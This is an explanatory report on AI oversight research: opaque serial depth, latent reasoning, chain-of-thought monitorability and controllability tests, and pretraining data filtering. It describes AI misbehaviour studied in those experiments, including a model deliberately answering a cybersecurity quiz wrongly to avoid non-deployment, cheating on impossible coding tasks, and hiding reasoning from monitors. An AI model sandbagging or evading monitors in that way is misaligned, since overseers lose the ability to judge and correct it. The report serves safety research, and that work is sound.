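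Ordinary scaling would take a long time to close that gap, whereas running the same layers twice doubles a model's depth immediately. Among open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the researchers estimate that depth will grow by about 22% a year and double every three to four years.

Figures from the two research groups are not comparable. Sheffield and colleagues calculate a depth of 1,954 for the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, less than half Brown-Cohen's 4,490, because Sheffield's gates can combine several operations in one step. For models with secret architectures, Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, with both calculated the same way.

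### Loops and shared memory

Looping adds depth without adding parameters, because the model stores each layer once and uses it several times. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs the same 22 layers twice and so works like a 44-layer model. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues argue that many reasoning problems need a lot of depth but not necessarily many parameters. On synthetic tasks such as addition, their looped models nearly matched unlooped models of the same total depth.

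Running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 120 layers once, so looping alone gives an overseer little reason to worry. But a developer may be able to change the number of loops later. Sheffield and colleagues point to a 2025 design by Geiping and colleagues in which the length of a forward pass can vary. A depth figure for such a model holds only for the settings the developer used to calculate it. In the 60-layer example, a fourth loop would push the depth past the 17,000 ceiling.

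Depth can grow much further if loops share memory. The software that runs a model avoids repeating work by storing the vectors that attention needs from earlier tokens in a key-value (KV) cache. Normally each layer uses only the stored vectors made for that layer, so information still cannot move from later layers to earlier ones. Geiping's team also proposed a version that shares the cache between loops. An early loop can then use what a late loop produced for the previous token, so the opaque path can pass through the loops again with every new token. Depth then grows in proportion to the length of the text, even if the model runs only a few loops per token. The September version of the Redwood proposal did not mention this problem; Sheffield and colleagues added it in November.

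Developers have a commercial reason to share caches across layers, because sharing saves memory. *Stochastic KV Routing* (Filippova, Grangier and colleagues, 2026) proposes such sharing and reports that the memory a cache takes up heavily affects the cost of running a model. Sharing doesn't add opaque depth if later layers reuse vectors from earlier ones, because information still moves only upwards. It does if earlier layers use vectors from later ones, so an engineer trying to save memory could accidentally remove the limit on unwritten reasoning.

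### Reasoning in vectors

In COCONUT, a latent-reasoning method from Meta, the model feeds its final hidden state straight back into the first layer instead of choosing a token. This lets it pass much more information to the next step. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 262,144, the size Gemma 3 uses, conveys at most 18 bits, while a hidden state of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 131,072 bits, though the model may not use all that capacity.

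Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that returning to the first layer greatly increases the length of the longest possible path through the network. In an older recurrent network, a layer passes its state to the same layer at the next token. The longest path then has at most L + T steps, where L is the number of layers and T is the number of tokens. With latent reasoning, the path can also return to the first layer at each new token, so the maximum is L × T. For 60 layers and 131,072 tokens, this raises the maximum from about 131,000 steps to about 7.9 million.

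Writing text alongside the vectors does not solve the problem. The full-bandwidth transformer, a 2026 design discussed by Sheffield and colleagues, produces ordinary tokens while also passing vectors forward. An overseer could read normal text from such a model while long reasoning took place in the vectors. Replacing the vectors with invented symbols doesn't help either, because the symbols have no meaning established by human use. Korbak and colleagues are more open to hybrids and want researchers to investigate whether some of them could keep part of the reasoning visible.

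Persistent memory raises a similar problem over longer periods. If a model stores vectors after one conversation and uses them in the next, it can keep adding to the same unwritten computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the number of layers and the length of the text then no longer limit opaque serial depth. Memories stored as readable text leave that depth unchanged.

### Diffusion and linear attention

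A text diffusion model produces a whole passage at once and revises it over several steps. Because it works on many tokens in parallel, it can finish in fewer steps than there are tokens, which could make it faster. In models such as LLaDA and Dream, only tokens pass from one step to the next, so both research groups count the steps as readable and the depth as low.

A reader may still be unable to tell why a model revised its draft. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a draft that changes from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7". A conventional chain of thought usually includes some of the reasoning as well as the answer, but opaque serial depth does not capture this difference.

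Other diffusion models, including Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, pass vectors along with the text, and Sheffield and colleagues assign these models a high depth. Researchers at Google DeepMind argue that they can often work out what DiffusionGemma's vectors encode. Sheffield and colleagues welcome this work, but they expect it to become less effective as models grow and doubt that it can fully replace a readable chain of thought.

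Linear attention is less worrying than it looks. In ordinary attention, each new token draws on every earlier one, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. Designs such as Mamba and DeltaNet instead keep a running summary in vectors and update it with each token, so the computation per token stays about the same. A computer could regroup these updates and combine them in parallel, much as it can add a list of numbers in pairs, and get the same result in far fewer sequential steps. The updates therefore don't form the long opaque chain they appear to, because circuit depth depends on the function the model computes, not the order in which a particular machine computes it. Mamba's depth is only moderately higher than that of a comparable transformer, and DeltaNet's overhead is somewhat larger.

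### Where the measure can mislead

Post-training does not change a model's calculated depth, even if RL turns its reasoning into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this so that companies can calculate depth before training. They considered requiring the written reasoning to stay legible, but they worry that companies would then train models to write clean English at the expense of honesty.

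A low depth figure means that long reasoning has to pass through tokens, but it doesn't show that people can understand them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a separate, partial test, in which researchers replace a model's reasoning with a paraphrase and check whether its performance falls. If it does, the model may be relying on something other than the ordinary meaning of the words, although unfamiliar phrasing alone can also hurt performance.

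The count can also go wrong for a particular design, and Sheffield and colleagues give DeepSeek-V4-Pro as an example. Each of its 61 layers performs two series of repeated rescaling operations, and each series adds 100 steps to the count, for a total of 12,200. But each series works on only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so it could not contain dangerous reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition, but say a company could justify leaving such operations out by disclosing little more than how much computation and how many learned parameters they involve.

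That reply works for DeepSeek, but other cases are less clear. Kimi-K3, another open-weight model, gets its extra depth from a form of linear attention. Sheffield and colleagues find the model somewhat concerning, though probably less so than one that reached the same depth by stacking more layers. Two models with the same figure may therefore deserve different levels of concern. These errors are small compared with the jump that latent reasoning would cause, so the measure is better at detecting a radical design change than at ranking similar models.

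Opaque serial depth also doesn't measure how much computation happens in parallel. A thousand agents that exchange vectors may have no more of it than a single deeply recurrent model running for the same time, but together they can do far more computation that people can't read. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the total computation of any group of models that communicate without readable text. Redwood Research wants companies to report depth and describe how their agents communicate.

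Depth limits what a model could do, but training determines how much of that depth the model uses, which may be very little. Training can also teach a model to fold several written steps into one forward pass, which raises its no-CoT capability without changing its depth. Sheffield and colleagues also support testing no-CoT capability directly, but the results depend on how testers elicit it. A model told to answer immediately may perform below its ability, while fine-tuning it for the test may teach it something it could not do before. The tests also require a trained model, so they come too late for a developer who is still choosing an architecture.

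## Experiments on architecture and scale

Finding out how much of its available depth a trained model uses requires experiments. In a study of the model lifecycle published on 10 November 2026, OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale up towards more intelligent systems. The study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

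OpenAI based this conclusion on two admittedly imperfect proxies, no-CoT capability and CoT controllability, neither of which measures monitorability itself. A model that can solve a problem without a chain of thought may still write one, and a model that can follow instructions about its chain of thought may never use that ability to hide anything. Still, OpenAI treats monitorability as a core part of its safety cases, so this finding was unwelcome, and the company's willingness to publish it is some reason to take it seriously.

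### Better text prediction and unwritten reasoning

OpenAI found that lower perplexity in a base model, meaning the model as it stands after pretraining, goes with better reasoning without a chain of thought. Researchers calculate perplexity from the probabilities that a model assigns to a text it has not seen before:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the actual token at position i. If the model assigned every actual token a probability of 1/8, the perplexity would be 8, as though it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. If the probability rose to 1/4, the perplexity would fall to 4.

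Pretraining is a plausible explanation for the link, because human writing often gives a result without the steps that led to it. To predict the "408" in "17 × 24 = 408", a model has to do the multiplication inside its forward passes. A model that predicts such text better has probably learned to do more computation before it writes anything.

The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that base models' perplexity correlates strongly with what the fine-tuned models can do without a chain of thought. It also makes the stronger claim that improving perplexity consistently increases this ability. A correlation across finished models can't establish that on its own, because larger models usually have more layers as well as lower perplexity, and the extra layers could help them reason without a chain of thought.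 A cleaner experiment would keep the architecture fixed, vary only the amount of pretraining, and check whether the ability still rose as perplexity fell.

draganover wants every frontier laboratory to publish how its base models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete with a given success rate. Figures from several companies would help to show whether the pattern holds across different architectures and datasets.

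If lower perplexity does cause the change, developers will find the change very hard to avoid. Pretraining works by reducing the model's loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity on the training text. A developer can decide against looping a model's layers and look for performance elsewhere, but deciding against lower perplexity would mean accepting a worse base model.

OpenAI's more limited finding on architecture is that some changes raised no-CoT capability, as expected from the theory of opaque serial depth. draganover gives looped transformers as an example and argues that such changes can add to the effect of lower perplexity.

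In September, however, OpenAI had said it was confident that architectural changes had not caused the drop in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability, according to the technology news site The Stack. Both statements can be true, because a design change could raise no-CoT capability in general without being the main reason for one model's drop. Comparing successive commercial models won't isolate the effect of architecture, because their size, data and RL usually change too.

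### Measuring monitorability directly

OpenAI researchers had already developed a more direct measure in December 2025. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, tests how accurately a monitor predicts a specified property of a model's actions, such as whether the model is cheating. The monitor is another language model, GPT-5 Thinking in most of the experiments, so the result depends on the monitor as well as the model it reads. For example, a monitor that could not process French would get no information from a model's reasoning in French, even if that reasoning was candid.

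To score a monitor, the researchers needed cases in which they already knew what the model had done. They built 13 evaluations, with 24 environments between them, and used three types of test:

| Type of test | How the researchers know what happened | What the monitor must find |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They run a task with and without a change, such as a hint at the answer, and attribute any shift in behaviour to the change | Evidence that the change influenced the model |
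| Process | They set problems with few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires one of a few theorems | Evidence that the model followed one of those solutions |
| Outcome-property | They set tasks whose outcome reveals the behaviour, such as a coding task that no one can complete honestly | Evidence of the decision behind that behaviour |

In the intervention tests, the researchers tell the monitor that the hint was present even when it was not. The monitor gets the same instructions in both cases, so it has to rely on what the model wrote or did.

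In one of these tests, the model takes a cybersecurity quiz after a warning that the company will not deploy it if it shows advanced knowledge. In some chains of thought, the model openly discussed choosing a wrong answer. In others, it gave a wrong answer without discussing the choice, and the researchers could not tell from a single case whether it had failed on purpose, so they could only compare many runs with and without the warning.

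They score the monitor with a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. A monitor with a TPR of 80% and a TNR of 95% scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. Random guessing scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores 0. The intervention tests use an adapted version of this measure.

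Guan and colleagues rejected F1, a more common score, because it changes with how often the model misbehaves. F1 combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of the monitor's flags that are correct. Suppose a monitor has a true positive rate and a true negative rate of 99%. If the model cheats in half the cases, the monitor's F1 is 0.99. If the model cheats in only 1% of cases, the monitor raises as many false alarms as correct ones, and its F1 falls to about 0.66. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases. With F1, a model could look harder to monitor just because it misbehaves less often.

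By this measure most frontier reasoning models were fairly monitorable, and those that reasoned for longer tended to score higher. Monitorability was weaker on some tests, including one of whether models reveal in their reasoning that they are trying to please the user. Monitors given only the chain of thought did much better than monitors given only actions and final answers. Guan and colleagues treat the results without the chain of thought as a baseline for how well overseers could monitor a model if its developer switched to latent reasoning. They also ran their tests on models they had deliberately trained to have less informative reasoning, and the tests detected the decline.

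Monitors that saw everything generally did best, but extra text can mislead a monitor. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked the work of GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought. OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of cases nor a reason for the difference. The monitor was closely related to the model it checked and may have shared its blind spots, so the result might not hold for an unrelated monitor.

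OpenAI has since released datasets and code so that other developers can report the monitorability of their own models, although some of the tests depend on private data.

### The price of a longer chain of thought

Guan and colleagues then asked how a model's size affects its monitorability. A larger model performs more computation for every token, so it may do more of its reasoning internally and less in writing. They trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100. The larger models were deeper and wider. They then trained every model with RL on the same maths, science and coding tasks.

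The researchers ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long it reasons before answering. They compared monitorability at points where the models had the same average score on standard tests in those three subjects. In general, a developer who planned to run a large model at low effort could get similar results from a smaller model at higher effort, which would be easier to monitor but use more computing power in total. This extra computation is part of the monitorability tax.

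A smaller model can use more computation than a larger one if it writes many more tokens. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter. In a hypothetical example, a model with 100 billion parameters that writes 1,000 tokens performs about 200 trillion operations, while a model with 20 billion parameters that writes 10,000 tokens performs about 400 trillion. The user may also wait longer for the smaller model's answer, because the model has to produce its tokens one after another. The researchers left waiting time out of their comparison.

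The developer could instead use the extra computing power to let the large model reason for longer, which would generally make that model easier to monitor too. The fairest comparison is therefore between two models that use the same amount of computing power. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the research, reports that in this comparison the smaller model is slightly less capable but much easier to monitor. A developer who chooses the smaller model therefore gives up some capability as well as using more computing power.

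The exact size of the tax is uncertain. The researchers trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs could have affected the results, and the medium-sized model was noticeably out of line with the others. They also tested capability on the kinds of problems the models had trained on, and the trade-off might be different on unfamiliar problems. Because the larger models had both more layers and wider ones, the experiment cannot show whether depth, which matters most in the theory, caused the difference.

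Even so, this evidence is unusually practical for design, because a company could improve monitorability by choosing a smaller model and letting it reason for longer, without inventing a new architecture. OpenAI said that developers might have to accept the tax to deploy more capable models safely in high-stakes settings, but did not say that it had done so itself. Inc. Russia points out that longer reasoning could noticeably raise costs for a company that handles millions of queries, so there is a commercial reason to choose a larger model that reasons more briefly.

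In suspicious cases, a developer could ask the model follow-up questions about what it has just done, which could take less compute than having it reason at length every time. Guan and colleagues kept the original reasoning in context, asked questions such as whether the model had used a hint, and gave the monitor the new chain of thought. This improved monitorability, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly at first. Monitors that saw only the model's reply, without the reasoning behind it, improved less. The researchers call the results preliminary.

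### Why RL lowered control in one experiment and raised it in others

Guan and colleagues also followed two of OpenAI's frontier RL runs, in which monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) looked for the same early gain across several model families and found that it depended heavily on the training data, including how varied the data was. RL's effect on monitorability therefore seems to vary, and two runs at one company are too few to predict what would happen in much larger runs.

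In March 2026, another experiment made RL look reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks for measuring controllability. Each task combines an ordinary test problem with an instruction about the reasoning. In an example reported by The Decoder, a model might have to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its chain of thought. The score is the share of chains of thought that comply.

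The researchers tested 13 models. Shivam, in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, lists five from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and five open-weight models. OpenAI reports scores between 0.1% and 15.4%. The Decoder reports a top score of 36.1%, for a Claude model, and neither account explains the difference. On either figure, even the best model failed most of the time. The models often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but continued anyway. Their scores rose slightly when the researchers told them they were being monitored.

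Larger models were somewhat better at controlling their reasoning, although the gains shrank as models grew. Longer reasoning and RL both lowered the scores. The score of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, fell by more than a factor of ten during RL on maths.

Eight months later, OpenAI reported in the lifecycle study that RL can increase controllability. By then, GPT-6 Astra had scored 60.9% on similar tasks, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to the Financial Express article *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

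The choice of training tasks may explain part of the reversal. OLMo's RL covered only maths, so it probably did little to reward following instructions about style or wording. Frontier developers train on a much broader mix of tasks, many with detailed instructions. A model that learns to follow instructions closely in its answers may also become better at following them in its reasoning. Researchers could test this hypothesis by running RL on the same model with and without tasks that reward close attention to instructions.

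Length may matter as well, because RL often teaches models to reason for longer, and a longer chain of thought gives a model more chances to break an instruction. A model that obeys an instruction in 99% of its sentences has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 sentences without a mistake, but only about a 2% chance of getting through 400. Its score would fall sharply even though its control over each sentence had not changed. The comparison between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 largely avoids this problem because it uses only chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Shorter reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain the rise in that comparison.

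Training data could also be part of the explanation. OpenAI found that model-generated data can increase controllability. If a new model has both more RL and more of this data than its predecessor, simply comparing the two models cannot separate the effects.

The March and November findings can both be true, since OpenAI claims only that RL can raise controllability, not that it always does. OpenAI also said in March that it did not know why scores were low or whether they would stay low. But GPT-6 Astra's score rose sharply, whereas extrapolating from OLMo would have suggested that more RL would keep frontier models' scores down. Results from small models can therefore mislead about the direction of an effect as well as its size. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on maths is an even poorer guide to how a frontier model would behave if it had something to hide, because the small model may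 not be capable of the necessary planning.

### How much the proxies reveal

OpenAI's forecast that monitoring will get harder depends on a link between the proxies and monitorability. For controllability, *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) calls this link an open question. It cites research in which controllability predicted whether models would obscure their reasoning after training on documents about monitoring. Some skills, such as starting sentences in a prescribed way, had some predictive value, but others, such as changing the case of letters, had none. Average controllability across many kinds of instruction could therefore rise sharply because of skills that have little to do with hiding reasoning.

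Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. This is evidence against treating a high controllability score as proof of deception, and OpenAI does not treat it that way. It is weaker evidence that controllability is harmless, since a model might have this ability but not use it in a particular test.

No-CoT capability, meaning how well a model performs without written reasoning, has a similar limitation. It shows how much reasoning a model could leave unwritten, but an overseer needs to know how much it actually leaves out. Developers train reasoning models to write whatever helps them reach a good answer, so the models may keep writing out steps they no longer need to write.

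No-CoT capability and controllability are useful proxies because monitors are hard to test directly. Guan and colleagues can test whether a monitor detects cheating only if the model cheats often enough, and better-aligned models will cheat less. Models may also recognise the tests and behave differently. Measuring the proxies doesn't require any misbehaviour, so developers can track them from one model to the next even when models misbehave too rarely for direct tests.

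OpenAI's forecast is reasonable about the direction of change, especially because a model's capability without a chain of thought has a clear theoretical link to its need to write one. The proxies do not show how capable a model must become before reading its chain of thought stops being worthwhile. The trend may be partly reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) added a stage of post-training that improved monitorability in test models whose reasoning had become less informative.

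### Does latent reasoning leave overseers with nothing?

Most of these experiments involve models that can write their reasoning down. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (August 2026) compares them with latent-reasoning models that use only a small number of vectors. An overseer of a latent-reasoning model can use an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal states, or try to translate the vectors back into text.

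The researchers added hints, such as an accidentally leaked answer or an opinion stated by the user, to maths problems and other questions. They then tested how well different monitors could tell whether a model had relied on a hint. The results depended more on the task and on the monitor's access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasoned in text or in vectors. One relevant property of the task was how far the correct answer limits the reasoning that could support it. For example, the answer to an equation must follow from valid steps, whereas people can give many plausible reasons for an answer to a looser question.

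This is encouraging, because it means that overseers can keep some insight into a model's reasoning even when it isn't written out. But latent reasoning could match written reasoning on this task simply because written reasoning is not very informative there. Exame reports that when Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time when it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Following a hint takes so little reasoning that a model has no need to write about it, whatever its architecture.

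Researchers also disagree about what hint tests measure. Zaman and Srivastava showed, according to Exame, that a hint can influence a model's written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

The main worry about latent designs is that a harmful plan could unfold over thousands of latent steps, and an overseer might not know in advance what it would involve. An overseer who tests whether a model relies on a hint, by contrast, is checking one simple fact and already knows what to look for. The August experiment used only a small number of vectors and did not address long plans.

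A developer can attach probes to its own models, but a customer or outside assessor who gets only the text cannot. If a model writes out its reasoning, the developer can show an assessor the chain of thought without handing over the model. An assessor of a model that reasons in latent states would need access to those states or would have to accept the developer's translation of them.

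## Experiments on pretraining data

Most of a language model's knowledge comes from its pretraining text. To limit what a model learns about weapons, a developer can leave out the relevant text, which researchers call data filtering. Trying to block or remove the knowledge after training works less well. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still contains the knowledge, and a determined user may be able to extract it. Unlearning methods, which adjust a trained model to remove specific knowledge, often only suppress it, so a little fine-tuning can bring it back.

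### How filtering works

Pretraining datasets contain hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read. Researchers therefore use a classifier to score each document for hazardous content and remove every document that scores above a chosen cut-off. They usually replace the removed documents with harmless ones so that the model trains on the same amount of text. They then pretrain a model from scratch and test both its hazardous knowledge and its general ability. To measure the filter's effect, they also train an otherwise identical model on unfiltered text.

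*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, compared six kinds of classifier for finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers used a small fine-tuned model because the most accurate classifier in trials, a much larger model working from written instructions, cost too much to run over a whole dataset. Adding the large model as a second check made the result worse, and the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real documents differ from the synthetic ones they had used to compare the classifiers.

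At the chosen cut-off, filtering with the small classifier lowered the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filtered model kept two-thirds of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point lead over guessing. Scores on code, prose and general knowledge did not drop significantly. The experiment shows that a filter can selectively remove some hazardous knowledge, although the unfiltered model was barely better than guessing.

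A stricter cut-off would remove more hazardous text, but also more useful science. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter harmed ordinary chemistry and biology most. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a biology classifier that caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. If 1% of a dataset of 100 million documents were hazardous, such a classifier would miss 20,000 of the million hazardous documents and remove about 1.25 million harmless ones.

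### Whether the ignorance lasts

That classifier comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the best-known public test of filtering, by researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, and Britain's AI Security Institute. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their first filter looked for terms associated with hazardous biology. About 92% of pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. A strict version removed every other document. A milder version, used for the last stage of pretraining, sent those documents to a classifier and removed about half as many. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

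Measuring the models' knowledge was difficult because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the public test the researchers started from. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and they also made a version that did not present the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no overall loss of ability outside biology.

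They then fine-tuned the models on hazardous material to test how quickly the knowledge returned. Safeguards added in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Even harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles undid circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous material, but it restored none of the hazardous knowledge in the filtered models. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which is little computation for a company or a state. The result therefore shows that filtering makes recovery take much more computation, but a well-funded group might still manage it.

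O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models answered questions about hazardous biology well when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped against this, so it complements filtering, but no combination of methods withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. The researchers argue that if a search tool can find the information, a person can too, so the model adds little. This is reasonable for a model of this size but less convincing for a frontier model, which might combine and apply what it reads far better than the person using it. A company with a closed model could make use of the weakness by training a filtered model and giving only trusted customers access to a database of the missing material.

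### Finer filters and larger models

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole article, even if only one sentence is a problem. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filtered individual tokens instead. The researchers either left the flagged tokens in place but stopped the model from learning to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show any dangerous ability, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

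After token replacement, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. After whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They also did slightly worse on biology, the subject closest to medicine, but showed no measurable loss in other sciences or the humanities. This is the most encouraging result so far for developers worried about losing useful science, although hazardous biology may be harder to separate from the rest of biology than medicine is.

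Rathi and Radford found that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject more reliably if it never studied that subject. After the same refusal training, the models with replaced tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and they refused hardly any more ordinary questions. Models trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think token filtering helps because the model only has to tell familiar material from unfamiliar material, which is easy. But the filtered models were poor at telling unfamiliar subjects apart, such as neurology and infectious disease, so a developer could not easily set a different rule for each.

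Filtering worked better as these models grew. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that a small model improves at any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which filtering does not affect. A larger model gains more from learning the subject itself, so it loses more when the subject is missing.

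There are reasons to be careful with this trend. The largest model was smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance* and far below frontier size, and the researchers trained each of the two largest sizes only once. When they tried to restore the knowledge, they fine-tuned every model on the same amount of data, so the attack was relatively weaker against the larger models. Most importantly, the trend measures each filtered model against an unfiltered model of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that in absolute terms the larger filtered models were still better at the missing subject than the smaller ones. Capability thresholds are about absolute ability, so a filter that keeps improving by the relative measure could still leave a future model above the threshold.

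### Reserving part of the network for hazardous knowledge

A model learns from any hazardous text that a filter misses. Selective gradient masking, which Shilov and colleagues developed in work affiliated with Anthropic, changes the network so that this text does less damage. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the hazardous subject. In one experiment, this part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 units in each layer's internal network.

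During training the algorithm computes gradients, which are the adjustments each parameter needs to predict the text better. The method blocks some of these adjustments, depending on how the developer has labelled the text:

| Label on the text | Parameters the model uses | Parameters that training adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Harmless | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
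| Uncertain or unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. The rest of the model has already been trained to work without them, so it loses little beyond what they stored.

The method tolerates labelling mistakes because of the behaviour in the last row of the table. Once the reserved part has started to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly adjusts that part too, even though nothing forces it to. The researchers call this absorption. They tested it by training a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removing the part reserved for Spanish. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, about 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same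 text, the model would have learned from all of it.

When used to remove biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia, the method did better than two filters, one that dropped only biology articles and one that also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general knowledge, the masked model had less biology knowledge than either filtered model. Restoring that knowledge took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, about as many as for the filtered models, compared with 13 million for a standard unlearning method. The method needed 5% to 6% more computing power to reach the same general performance. The Wikipedia model had only 254 million parameters, and the researchers present the work as a proof of concept.

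Roland and colleagues extended the idea to four subjects at once: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. They added a separate small module for each subject to every layer. The developer can switch each subject's modules on or off after training, so a single model with 800 million parameters has 16 possible configurations. For example, the developer could enable the virology modules only for vetted laboratories.

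They scored their models with a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training steps an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss ÷ steps in its full run

A ratio of 0.5 on virology means that the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model halfway through training. When the researchers hid the labels on half the data, the ratio on the subjects meant to be removed was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with the modules. But they hid the labels at random, whereas real classifiers make systematic mistakes, such as overlooking a whole style of writing. Nobody knows yet whether absorption works when the mistakes are systematic.

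If a filter removes too much, the developer has to pretrain again to restore the knowledge properly. With modules, the developer can leave a module on if it turns out to contain useful science. Filtering also takes a separate run to make a version for each group of customers. In the main experiment, five filtered models took five runs, while the modular design produced the same five versions in one. But modules only help with subjects the developer picked before pretraining. Knowledge of a hazard that nobody foresaw would be spread through the general part of the model, and turning off a module would not remove it.

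A developer can get some of these benefits without redesigning the network by pretraining on filtered text and then training small add-ons for the sensitive subjects. In the main tests, these add-ons did about as well as modules, but they did worse when the researchers switched on several at once or hid half the labels. So the case for changing the architecture depends mainly on label quality, which is probably quite poor for web-scale data.

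This is the clearest example so far of a safety requirement determining part of a network's design, but it has only been done in research models. In *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic says it has not used the modules in any production model and is not sure it ever will. The modules would complicate training, and no one has tested whether the separation survives post-training. Some hazardous knowledge may also be too entangled with ordinary science for any method to separate.

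### Shaping conduct through pretraining text

Filtering weapons knowledge out of pretraining data addresses misuse. Pretraining data might also affect misalignment, because it includes a lot of fiction, journalism and research about AI systems that turn against people. A model trained to predict this text may learn that AI systems behave this way.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this idea on four models with 6.9 billion parameters. One trained on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. For one model, these documents described AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, and for the other, badly. The researchers gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the misaligned one.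 They had based the synthetic documents on one set of scenarios and held out a second set to test whether any effect carried over.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good conduct added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. This is useful because developers can generate documents more easily than they can find every story about a rogue AI. Chen and colleagues had suggested filtering out papers that describe misaligned behaviour. These results suggest that this would help somewhat, but that adding good examples would be a better use of effort.

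Most of the effect persisted after post-training. The researchers fine-tuned all four models on the same conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had seen good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model that had seen bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, which would not be expected if models simply copied what they read. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier for post-training to correct.

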